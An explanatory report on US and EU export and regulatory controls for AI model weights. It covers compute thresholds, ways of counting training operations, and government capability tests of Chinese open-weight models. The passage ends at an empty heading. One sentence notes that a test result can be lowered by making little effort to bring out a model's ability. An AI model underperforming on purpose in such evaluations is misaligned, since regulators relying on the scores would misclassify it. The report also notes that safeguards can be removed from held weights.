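# Measuring AI models for export controls on model weights: staff, secure testing, reporting and rulings

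## What model weights are and how export law reaches them

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and whoever holds the file that contains them can run the model. Export controls on weights limit which people and companies abroad, and in some cases which foreigners at home, may receive that file. Governments have controlled exports of dual-use goods (civilian products with military uses), from machine tools to computer chips, for decades. The United States added the weights of the most advanced models to its control list in January 2025 and removed them in November 2026 without ever enforcing the listing.

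For such a rule to work, a government has to decide which models it covers and then find out whether the covered files have stayed where they are allowed. Both problems are easier to solve for chips and machine tools.

### What the file contains

A developer begins with an architecture, a design for a long chain of mathematical operations, and writes it as computer code. At first the model produces nonsense. The developer then trains it by feeding it very large quantities of data, scoring its outputs and adjusting the numbers in the chain, called weights, so that the next outputs score a little better. After enough rounds the model is useful. Training produces these weights and leaves the design and code much as they were.

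The case for controlling weights rests on that difference. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls on dual-use goods, made the official US case in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). This rule listed weights as a controlled item. BIS argued that architectures and supporting code are often public, and that where they are not, a rival may be able to reverse-engineer them with far less effort than training takes. The weights of an advanced model come only from running thousands of advanced chips for several months or more. A hostile state that had collected every other part of a model therefore still could not use it without the weights.

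Copying a model's weights, by contrast, costs almost nothing. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3 in July 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?*, a paper on how far states can rely on foreign AI, gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive.

Someone who obtains a copy of the weights still needs chips to run the model, though far fewer than it took to train. They do not get the training data or the staff who could build the next version, so the copy becomes outdated over time. But it works from the first day, without the developer's supervision. Developers train and program their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with a biological weapon, and BIS noted that those safeguards are easier to remove for someone who has the weights. No one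 can recall the file. In the bureau's assessment, one diversion could give a terrorist group permanent use of everything the model can do, and further copies would be hard to stop.

### Sending the file and answering queries

Most customers of the leading American AI companies never receive the model weights. Vagle (2026) explains in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that these companies have traditionally kept the weights private, run the model on their own servers and sold access through an application programming interface, or API. The customer's software sends a question and gets back an answer, and the company can log the exchange, refuse it or close the account. With a published (open-weight) model, users download the weights and run the model themselves, so the developer can't do any of these things.

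In January 2025 BIS built its control around this distinction. The rule would require a licence to move the file abroad but not to query the model from abroad, and it put no new restrictions on APIs. The aim was to give foreign users most of the benefit while keeping the file in a guarded place. BIS had earlier treated cloud computing similarly. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's briefing, quotes BIS's advice that renting out computing capacity fell outside the regulations, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user."

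The government has since moved away from both positions. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told the developer Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use two of its hosted models (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). In November it extended the chip controls to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The statute may not extend that far. WilmerHale points out that BIS had backed a bill to bring remote access within the law, apparently because it thought it lacked the power to control it, and that the bill has not passed.

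To guard a file, the people running a control would have to watch the places that store it and the networks that lead out of them. Controlling queries is a very different job, because they would have to know the nationality of every user, and a popular product may have millions.

### The vocabulary of export control

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS writes the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), maintains the list of controlled items, decides licence applications together with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, and pursues violators. In the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau describes its mission as running an effective control system while "promoting continued U.S. strategic technology leadership", two aims that conflict fairly often.

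A **control-list entry** describes an item by its technical features and gives it a code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). These descriptions can be exact. For example, 3A090.a, the entry for advanced AI chips, covers a chip with a "total processing performance" of 4,800 or more, or one with 1,600 or more if its performance density is also at least 5.92. An engineer with the chip's specifications can work out in an afternoon whether the entry covers it.

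An **export** is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A laboratory in California that copies a weights file to its own server in Dublin has exported it, even though it has sold nothing and the file has not left the company. Sending the file on from Dublin to Nairobi would be a re-export, which the 2025 entry also covered.

A **deemed export** happens without anything crossing a border. Suppose the same laboratory gives a copy of controlled weights to a visiting Brazilian engineer in its California office. US law treats this as an export to Brazil. Applying this principle strictly would have been awkward for AI companies, which employ many foreign researchers. BIS therefore waived it in the 2025 rule for employees of companies headquartered in the United States or in one of 18 favoured destinations, mostly allies.

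A **licence** is the government's permission for a particular export. BIS also announces how it generally intends to decide applications for each kind of item and destination. Until January 2026, for instance, applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China faced a presumption of denial. BIS then changed this to case-by-case review, subject to conditions, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The chip still needed a licence, but approval became more likely.

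Export controls mostly do not cover published material. BIS generally does not require licences for technology that anyone can already obtain, and for this reason its 2025 entry for weights left out published models. Once a developer posts its weights online, the list in effect no longer covers them.

### Classifying a model and checking on it afterwards

**Classification** is the decision whether a given model falls under an entry. For a chip, this is arithmetic on known specifications that stay the same for the life of the product. The features of a model that worry governments, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, aren't listed on a specification sheet, so someone has to test for them or find a stand-in. In 2025, BIS chose the amount of computing used in training as a stand-in and called it "a reasonable proxy" for performance. An exporter could apply this test to its own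 model, ask BIS for a ruling, or rely on a technical opinion from the Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute, the government's model-testing body at the time.

**Verification** means checking whether the developer of a controlled model and its customers are keeping to the terms. This is also easier for chips, because an inspector can count the racks in a data centre and find that some are missing. Someone who steals a weights file by copying it leaves the original in place, so the evidence has to come from records of who opened the file, the security of the machines that hold it, and what the developer knows about its customers. The 2025 rule relied on conditions of this kind. It would have let companies from the favoured destinations receive controlled weights without a licence, but only if they had specified security measures in place.

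Classification needs engineers who can test a model and computers to test it on, while verification is closer to auditing and counter-intelligence and needs different staff. If officials misclassify a dangerous model as uncontrolled, nobody checks on it, however good the inspectors are. If they classify it correctly but cannot verify compliance, honest companies bear the burden of the rule and the weights may be exported anyway.

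### Why the measurement goes out of date

A control list entry for a machine tool can last for years, but the evidence suggests that one for AI models would go out of date much sooner. Woodward and Rogoyski cite figures that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in March 2026 from a test that realistically simulates an attack on a company network. Eighteen months earlier, the best publicly available models had made almost no progress on it. By early 2026 the best one was completing more than half, nearly six times as many steps as its predecessor, at about £65 for a full attempt. Within a year and a half, a test that had been too hard to separate dangerous models from harmless ones had become able to do so.

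There is little point in guarding a closed model when an equally good one is free to download. BIS accepted this in January 2025 and exempted closed models less capable than the best published one. At that time it knew of no published model that had used enough computing to reach its control threshold. Kimi K3 shows how quickly such a judgement needs revisiting. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, British and American government testers published a joint assessment of its cyber abilities. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. On a set of 41 recent software flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, whereas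 the best closed models did so on about 20. The closed models were still well ahead, so a control on them would still have served a purpose, though the answer could have been different a few months earlier or later.

The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the comparison is little guide to how those models perform for customers. Kimi K3's overall cyber score also came from a single benchmark, the set of 41 flaws, and Woodward and Rogoyski caution that its margin of error is therefore wide. The gap might have been larger or smaller with a different benchmark or more effort to draw out each model's abilities. An official who classifies a model on such a result needs to know how the testers got it and should expect better methods to overturn it.

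Rule-making is slow by comparison. The American entry for weights lasted 22 months, longer than the 18 months in which the British simulation went from nearly impossible to half solved. BIS foresaw the problem and wrote in 2025 that it would consider better measures of capability as they appeared, but it never had occasion to adopt one.

### The American listing and its removal

BIS created ECCN 4E091, the entry for model weights, in a framework that became known as the Diffusion Rule. The entry covered closed-weight models trained with 10^26 or more computing operations and required a licence for every destination. BIS would presume denial for most destinations and approval for 18 favoured ones. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, with compliance due from 15 May and the security measures for foreign recipients due in January 2026.

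None of this bound anyone in practice. In May 2025, under a new administration, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. Its head, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, told enforcement officials not to enforce it in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The entry stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for eighteen months. When the Commerce Department wanted to restrict two models in June 2026, it wrote to their developer instead of relying on the entry.

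The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally removed the weights entry, 4E091, along with the rest of the Diffusion Rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This is an interim final rule (one that takes effect first and invites comments afterwards) dated 19 November 2026, and most of it is about chips and data centres. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm's guide from 1 December, expressly lists the removal of 4E091. The November rule also deleted a companion provision through which the United States had claimed jurisdiction over weights that foreign companies trained on chips made with American technology. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026), from 2 December, describes the rule as in effect. BIS is taking comments for 60 days from publication, so the text could still change.

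The United States now has no control-list entry written for model weights, but the 2018 statute that lets it create one remains in force. BIS could add a new entry by another interim rule, as quickly as it added the first, or tell an individual company by letter that it needs a licence. Weights that a developer keeps private are also still subject to the EAR's general prohibitions, such as those on exports to embargoed countries and for weapons programmes.

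Neither the European Union's dual-use list, as revised in September 2025, nor Britain's 2025 list had an entry for model weights. China's 2025 catalogue of restricted export technologies covered some AI techniques, including personalised recommendation, but did not name weights. Any of the three governments may have amended its list during 2026.

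## Classifying a model by the computing used to train it

BIS's ECCN 4E091 covered the weights, also called parameters, of any closed-weight model trained with 10^26 or more operations. An operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. Applying the rule required counting the operations used in training, but not testing the model.

Developers of advanced models set a "compute budget" before training begins, so they can tell months ahead whether a model is likely to cross the licensing threshold. But two competent engineers can calculate different totals for the same training run, and near the threshold that difference can determine whether the developer needs a licence.

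### What BIS counted

In its notes to the entry, the Bureau of Industry and Security counted the arithmetic done in pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from broad data, and in any later training. Fine-tuning, a shorter round that adapts the model to particular tasks, therefore added to the total, but collecting and curating the data did not. Developers had to include every step that training requires, in all relevant layers of the model, "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations". This most naturally means that they should count the arithmetic the training requires in theory, however inefficiently the chips performed it.

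Developers can also train a model on text that another model generated, known as synthetic data. Without a rule for this, a developer could use a lot of computing to train one model, train a second on its output, and export the second with a low operation count. Under BIS's rule, if more than 10 per cent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add all the operations used to train it as well.

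Different versions of one model counted as a single source, so a developer could not stay under a tenth by drawing on several fine-tuned copies. If several closed models supplied the data, the developer added only the largest of their training totals. No operation counted twice, so if model A helped to train B and C, and both helped to train D, then D's total included A's operations only once.

Under the ten per cent test, a small difference in training data can decide whether the entry applies. Suppose a model's own training used 4 × 10^25 operations, and it learned partly from a closed model trained with 8 × 10^25. If the closed model's data accounts for 9 per cent of the training, the total stays at 4 × 10^25 and the entry does not apply. At 11 per cent, the total rises to more than 1.2 × 10^26 and the entry applies. The two versions would probably perform almost identically.

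### Counting from the model and counting from the chips

Engineers can estimate training compute from the model's design or from the hardware used to train it. The European Commission (2025) describes both methods in its guidelines for developers of general-purpose AI models, and BIS derived the design-based method in a note to its entry.

BIS's example is a single layer with I inputs and O outputs. Every input connects to every output, so the layer has N = I × O weights. To process one item of data, the computer multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running total. That is two operations per weight, or 2N. It then works backwards through the layer to find out how to adjust the weights. This takes 4N, because the computer has to work out both how each weight contributed to the error and how much of the error to pass back to the layer before. One item therefore costs 6N,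 and a data set of D items costs 6ND. In a language model the items are tokens, the words and pieces of words into which developers split text:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The hardware method starts from what the chips could have done at full speed and reduces it to what they did:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed comes from the chip's specifications. Utilisation is the average share of that speed the chips achieve, and it is well below 100 per cent because they spend much of their time waiting for data.

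A hypothetical developer trained a closed model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. It ran 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, for 150 days at 40 per cent utilisation.

From the model: 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

From the chips: 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 12,960,000 seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10^26

On the first count, 4E091 does not cover the weights. On the second it does.

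The two results are only 8 per cent apart, and a small error in any of the inputs would explain the gap. At 37 per cent utilisation, the hardware figure falls to 9.6 × 10^25 and the methods agree. Even at 40 per cent, the chips need almost 145 days to reach 10^26, so six days of stoppages missing from the calculation would put the model below the threshold. Another 1.7 trillion tokens would raise the first estimate above it.

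### Which records settle the matter

The developer's own files contain the figures needed to work out the computing used in training. The model's configuration file gives the exact number of parameters. The training log gives the number of tokens processed, including repeats, which can greatly increase the total. One of the sample models in the Commission's annex went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion. Scheduling logs show how many chips worked on the run and on which days. Crash reports help identify arithmetic that contributed nothing to the final model, because after a failure the developer goes back to the last saved copy and repeats some of the work.

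Utilisation needs the most care. Some developers save memory by having the chips recompute intermediate results instead of storing them. The European Commission leaves this work out of the total, so a utilisation figure that includes it is too high. Chips also run faster on less precise numbers, so the peak speed in the formula has to match the number format the developer used. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision.

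The formula based on the model omits the work of comparing each token with the others in the passage that the model is reading. The Commission treats this work as negligible for large models, and it is usually a small share of the total. A standard approximation of its size, relative to the computing that the formula counts, is the length of the passage divided by twelve times the model's width (the number of values that represent each token inside the model). With a width of 16,384 and passages of 8,192 tokens, that is one twenty-fourth. Adding a twenty-fourth to 9.6 × 10^25 gives 10^26, which is exactly the threshold. BIS asked for "all relevant operations", so the developer would have had to include this work.

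People outside the company mostly have to guess at utilisation. For a sample image model, the Commission took a figure of 200,000 chip-hours from the public documentation and assumed 50 per cent utilisation. The same assumption would put the model in the example at 1.3 × 10^26 operations, while assuming 30 per cent would put it at 7.8 × 10^25. To enforce a compute threshold, an export-control office therefore needs a legal right to see the logs and staff who can read them.

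### What reinforcement learning does to the count

After pre-training, the developer may train the model further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a large number of problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. If this takes another 10^25 operations, the first estimate rises from 9.6 × 10^25 to 1.06 × 10^26, and the weights now need a licence. An official who classified the model at the end of pre-training would have been right at the time, but that classification would no longer be correct for the updated weights.

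The extra 10^25 is also harder to count. Generating an attempt takes only the forward pass, two operations per parameter for each token, while learning from it takes the usual six. Suppose the developer trains on one attempt in ten and discards the rest. It reaches 10^25 operations after generating about 9.6 trillion tokens and learning from just under one trillion. An engineer who applies the 6ND formula only to the tokens the model learned from gets 2.3 × 10^24, which brings the total to 9.8 × 10^25, and the model appears to be exempt.

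BIS's wording covers all steps of later training, which suggests the higher figure. In a similar case, the Commission explicitly requires a developer that generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best ten to count the computing for all 100, because it could not have picked the ten without the others.

### The European presumption

The EU sets its threshold at 10^25, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the AI Act presumes that a model trained with more computing than this matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The law then classifies it as a general-purpose model with "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the Commission and take on extra safety duties, but the classification does not create a licence requirement for exporting the weights. Developers can contest the classification, and the Commission can designate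 further models itself.

Under the Commission's guidelines, developers should count all computing that contributed to the model's capabilities. The count excludes computing used for tests, for research whose only contribution was what the staff learned from it, and for training auxiliary models, such as those that grade attempts in reinforcement learning. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

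| Work | ECCN 4E091 | EU guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts if one model's data takes more than 10% of training operations | Counts, including discarded samples |
| Training the larger model from which a smaller one learns | Counts above the same 10%, if the larger model is closed | Does not count |
| Training models that the developer later merges | No specific rule | Counts |
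| Training models that grade attempts | No specific rule | Does not count |
| Running the finished model | Does not count | Does not count |

Developers in the EU may use either method of estimation, provided that in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. They are also supposed to document their assumptions. The Commission allows this margin partly because some developers have to make the estimate before training is over. Such a margin is tolerable for a reporting duty, since a mistake results in an unnecessary notification or a late one. It would be more of a problem for a licence rule. If estimates near 10^26 could be wrong by 30 per cent, the true figure for any model with an estimate between about 7.7 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^26 might be on the other side of the threshold. BIS set no margin in 4E091, so exporters in that range had a strong reason to ask for a ruling.

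### Distilled, merged and sparse models

In distillation, a developer trains a small model (the student) on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). In this example, the teacher is the 400-billion-parameter model above, after its reinforcement learning. The student has 30 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens, 2 trillion of them generated by the teacher. Training the student takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations, and generating the teacher's share of the data takes another 1.6 × 10^24. The EU guidance counts only these two amounts, and their total of 3.4 × 10^24 is about a third of what triggers the presumption. 4E091 also adds the 1.06 × 10^26 operations used to train the teacher, because a fifth of the student's training data came from one closed model, so the student needs a licence.

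Both answers have flaws. The European count misses that a good student can pick up much of its teacher's skill with a small fraction of the computing. The American count would cover every such student of a controlled model, even a tiny one that can only translate text. It also requires the developer to know the teacher's total, which a company that distils a competitor's model through an API does not know. The American approach still seems better for an export control. The control is meant to keep certain abilities from spreading, and a rule that ignored the teacher would leave an obvious way round it.

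A developer can merge two models by averaging their weights, which takes almost no computing, and the Commission then counts the training behind both. Suppose that the two share a base model that took 5 × 10^25 operations, and that each received another 10^25 of its own. Adding their totals gives 1.2 × 10^26, but this counts the base twice. Counting it once gives 7 × 10^25. BIS's ban on double counting would lead to the lower figure, although BIS wrote the ban for synthetic data and included no rule on merged models. Either way, an official has to know where the weights came from, which the log of the final training run may not record.

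BIS treated a covered foreign-made model as still covered after quantisation, which compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely, so compression does not raise the same difficulty.

Sparse models can produce the largest errors. A dense model uses every parameter to process each token, but a sparse model uses only some of them, so its total number of parameters is a poor guide to the amount of arithmetic. Consider a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size that Woodward and Rogoyski give for Kimi K3, and assume for illustration that 100 billion of them are active for each token and that the developer trained it on 40 trillion tokens. The 6ND formula gives 6.7 × 10^26 operations if it includes all the parameters, which is far above the American threshold, but 2.4 × 10^25 if it includes only the active ones, which is far below. The lower figure is correct because BIS and the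 Commission both count operations actually performed. The Commission offers the 6ND formula only for certain dense models. For other designs, it describes a general method in which the developer multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass.

### Computing at the time of use

A developer can also improve a model's results after training by letting it reason for longer, or by having it attempt a problem many times and keeping the best answer. Neither the American nor the European count includes this computing, which is small compared with training. Having the 400-billion-parameter model write a million tokens on a single problem takes 8 × 10^17 operations, less than a hundred-millionth of the 10^26 threshold.

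The training total leaves out the computing used to run the model, which is a serious omission for a control on weights. Whoever receives the file decides how much computing to use on each task, and the training total is the same whether the recipient is a student with one rented server or an intelligence service with a data centre. Adding this computing to the total would not help, because nobody can know in advance how much a future holder will use. Officials can learn more by testing what the model can do with ample computing.

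### How well compute still tracks ability

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defended its use of training compute as a measure by citing research on how models improve with scale. It wrote that there was a general consensus that "given a fixed model architecture" more compute goes with better performance. That condition matters because developers constantly change their architectures and training methods. In the same document, BIS acknowledged that private advances in algorithms let the makers of closed models get more ability from the same compute. As such methods spread, models below a fixed compute threshold come to match older ones above it.

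Compute is also a general measure, so it can miss many specific dangers. One of the bureau's own examples was a model that was trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences and could help non-experts make weapons. Such a specialised model may need far less than 10^26 operations to train. Even among ordinary small models, size is not a reliable guide to the amount of computing used in training. The Commission's annex includes a language model with 600 million parameters that took 1.3 × 10^23 operations to train, nearly twice as many as the 7.5 × 10^22 used for another with 3.8 billion parameters.

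Meanwhile, the training compute of frontier models is rising past the threshold. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to brief member states on an update. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported a revision together with a rebuttal mechanism. The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that it adopts itself. It had still not committed to doing so by April 2026, the journalist Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. He described the threshold as a product of 2023 and expected tens of models to pass it within months.

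Those numbers show that the 10^25 threshold no longer singles out a handful of leading models. They are weaker evidence on whether models trained with more compute are still usually more capable. Checking that requires training totals and test scores for the same models, and the leading developers seldom publish the totals. The British cyber results do suggest how much a fixed threshold can miss. The nearly sixfold gain in the simulated network attack built up over eighteen months, across several models from different developers, and a compute rule would have flagged it only when one of those models happened to cross the threshold.

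### A cheap first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds can accept most of this and still want one. A training total is available before the model is finished, and an official can check it from logs without running the model or handling dangerous material. It is also harder to manipulate than a test result, which a developer could lower by making little effort to bring out the model's full ability. A threshold of 10^26 operations also exempts most of the industry. Reaching it takes the developer in the example about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $140 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. A university group or small start-up is unlikely to spend that much on one model.

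This is a good argument for using compute to decide which models to examine, but a weaker one for the way BIS used it. Under 4E091, crossing 10^26 operations was enough to trigger the licence requirement unless one of the exclusions tied to published models applied, and BIS did not ask for a test of what the model could do. The EU's threshold is closer to a filter, because developers can argue that their model does not belong in the category and the Commission can add models below the threshold.

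A filter should also have a lower threshold than a final test, because a later examination can clear a harmless model that the filter stops, but a dangerous model that it misses may never be examined. A lower threshold also means more models to examine. With tens of models above 10^25 operations, a regulator has to find the staff to examine them all, or raise the threshold and accept that it will miss more dangerous models.

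## Adjusting the line as published models improve

ECCN 4E091 had a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations and a second line that could rise without a new rule. The entry exempted a closed model above 10^26 if its developer had used less computing than matching the best published model would take. When a developer anywhere in the world published a better model, this second line could rise, and some closed models would no longer need a licence.

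To apply the exemption, officials had to track how good the published models were and convert that into a number of training operations.

### What the entry left out

The entry did not cover published weights, but weights that are free to download are not necessarily "published" in the legal sense. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), a summary for exporters, notes that this depends on the terms of the model's licence. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot AI eventually released Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence. An official would have had to read that licence before using Kimi K3 as grounds to move the line for everyone else.

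The Bureau of Industry and Security described the comparison for closed models in a note to the entry. An official has to find the most advanced published model "according to an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", then estimate how many operations a developer would need to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. This estimate is the line, and it can differ from the number of operations used to train the published model. For example, if the published model's developer used 2.25 × 10^26 operations, but the most efficient published methods would need only 1.5 × 10^26 to match it, the line is 1.5 × 10^26.

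BIS added that the threshold should not fall as algorithms improve. Otherwise a company could export a model lawfully in March and need a licence for the same model in June because a university had published a more efficient training method. The provision gave exporters some certainty, but it also meant the threshold would hardly ever come down, though it could rise.

Modified models needed their own exemption. A company that trains published weights further and keeps the result private has a closed model, and its total includes all the computing used to train the original. BIS pointed out that small firms had built many of the best translation applications on published models, and such a firm could have needed a licence. It therefore exempted modified models unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the moving line, whichever was higher. The two limits are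 equal when the line is at 10^26 operations, and above that the percentage limit is higher.

Summaries of the rule differ on these figures. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a law firm's guide, gives 2.5 × 10^25 and 25 per cent, as in the entry. Mondaq gives 10^25 and 10 per cent. BIS's introduction to the rule gives 2 × 10^25 instead of 2.5 × 10^25, but the entry is the part that amends the regulations. With the line at 1.5 × 10^26, the entry allows 3.75 × 10^25 operations of extra training, while Mondaq's figures would allow only 1.5 × 10^25. A company that had added 3 × 10^25 operations and relied on Mondaq would have applied for a licence it did not need.

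### A worked example

Suppose matching the best published model would take an estimated 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and an American company has trained a closed model with 1.2 × 10^26. The closed model is over the fixed threshold but under the moving line, so 4E091 does not apply to it. If matching the best published model a month earlier would have taken an estimated 8 × 10^25 operations, the company would have needed a licence then, even though its own model has not changed.

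Suppose the estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The true line could be as low as 7.5 × 10^25, which is below the fixed threshold, so the exemption would have no effect and the company would need a licence. The line could also be as high as 3 × 10^26, which would exempt every closed model up to that size. So a closed model between 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 may or may not need a licence. The model in the example needs one if the estimate is more than 25 per cent too high.

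A factor of two is not a pessimistic assumption, because outsiders have to guess at utilisation. In the earlier example, that guess alone could move the total by two-thirds. Because the line moves, they also have to guess how much computing a developer would need with the best published methods, which is not recorded in any log.

Even a good estimate would soon need replacing. Chinese developers released three leading models for public download between April and July 2026: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. If officials overlook such a model, companies keep applying for licences they no longer need. Overrating one exempts closed models that are better than anything available for download, and copies may be abroad before anyone notices the mistake. Someone therefore has to test published models as they appear and revise the estimate.

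### How companies were to learn where the line stood

An exporter that classified its own model was to rely on guidance from BIS's website or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. BIS wrote in its introduction as though the institute and the department would decide which published model was the most powerful, but the entry only let exporters rely on technical opinions "should such opinions have been published".

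Without an opinion or guidance, a company would have struggled to work out where the line was. It knew its own training total, but it would have had to estimate a competitor's. It would also have had to choose the benchmarks, because the entry did not name any. ArentFox Schiff advised readers who found the comparison difficult to send BIS a classification request. Exporters never had to rely on an opinion, because BIS did not enforce the rule.

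The government went on testing published models for other reasons. The AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI says the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate the most advanced Chinese models. The strongest published models of mid-2026 were Chinese, so CAISI was in practice doing the first half of the work needed to adjust the line.

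### What government testers found in 2026

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields: cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the results, CAISI (2026) borrowed a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model gets an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and the chance of success depends only on the difference between the two:

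probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI estimated the scores that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving each of the five fields equal weight. This method allows comparisons between models that were not all tested on the same benchmarks.

On CAISI's published scale, each additional 200 points roughly triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93 per cent of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

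GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was probably the most capable published model at the time, and roughly level overall with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which puts it about six months behind. On cyber tasks it matched Opus 4.6, released in February. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own rented servers, so it did not rely on the developer's service. As in the later Kimi K3 tests, CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards, such as filters.

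The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran its own cyber tests on both models. It used 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the two models four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for published models through most of 2025. The institute trusted the results from the short tasks more because it had far fewer simulated networks. It also thought it had slightly underestimated the published models, since it had made no special effort to improve their performance.

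| Published model | Test | Comparable closed model | Difference in release dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
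| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Kimi K3 is missing from the table because the joint report of 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), gives no estimate of its lag in months. The testers ran only a selection of cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. They measured its gap to the closed models and also found it clearly ahead of GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, the set of 41 software flaws, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, and averaged 17 steps in the simulated corporate network, against 11. That network had no active defenders, so the network result applies to small, poorly protected companies.

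New releases leave testers little time. CAISI (2026) released its GLM-5.2 results on 17 July, a day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and ten days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. A line based on GLM-5.2 might have needed revising within two weeks.

### From test scores to training operations

All these results compare what models can do. The moving line was also based on ability, but it was expressed as a number of operations, and none of the reports estimates how much computing it would take to match the models tested. Knowing that GLM-5.2 is about as good as GPT-5.2 would help only someone who also knew how many operations it took to train GPT-5.2. Even that total would reflect any gains from OpenAI's private methods, and BIS's note allowed only published methods.

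A simpler rule would skip the conversion and exempt any closed model that scores below the best published one, but it would still leave close cases. CAISI scored GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller closed model from OpenAI, at 749, plus or minus 46 points, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a published model, at 800, plus or minus 28. The published model was probably better, but the ranges overlap, so an official ruling on GPT-5.4 mini could not have been sure.

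The choice of benchmarks matters more than these margins. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and on three mathematics competitions, DeepSeek V4 Pro was never more than six points behind GPT-5.5. It scored 44 per cent against GPT-5.5's 78 on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, and 32 per cent against 71 on a set of hacking puzzles. An average of the science and mathematics tests would have put the published model almost level with the best closed one, and nearly every American model would have been exempt. A line based on the hacking puzzles would have kept many more of them under control.

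BIS's phrase "widely used benchmarks" suggests public tests, which developers know well and can prepare for. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro matched closed models that were only two months old, whereas CAISI, which chose its tests before seeing the results, found a lag of eight months. CAISI's figures are not exact either. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommended, and its ExploitBench score was 21 per cent in CAISI's own report but 24 per cent in the joint one.

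### When a similar model is free to download

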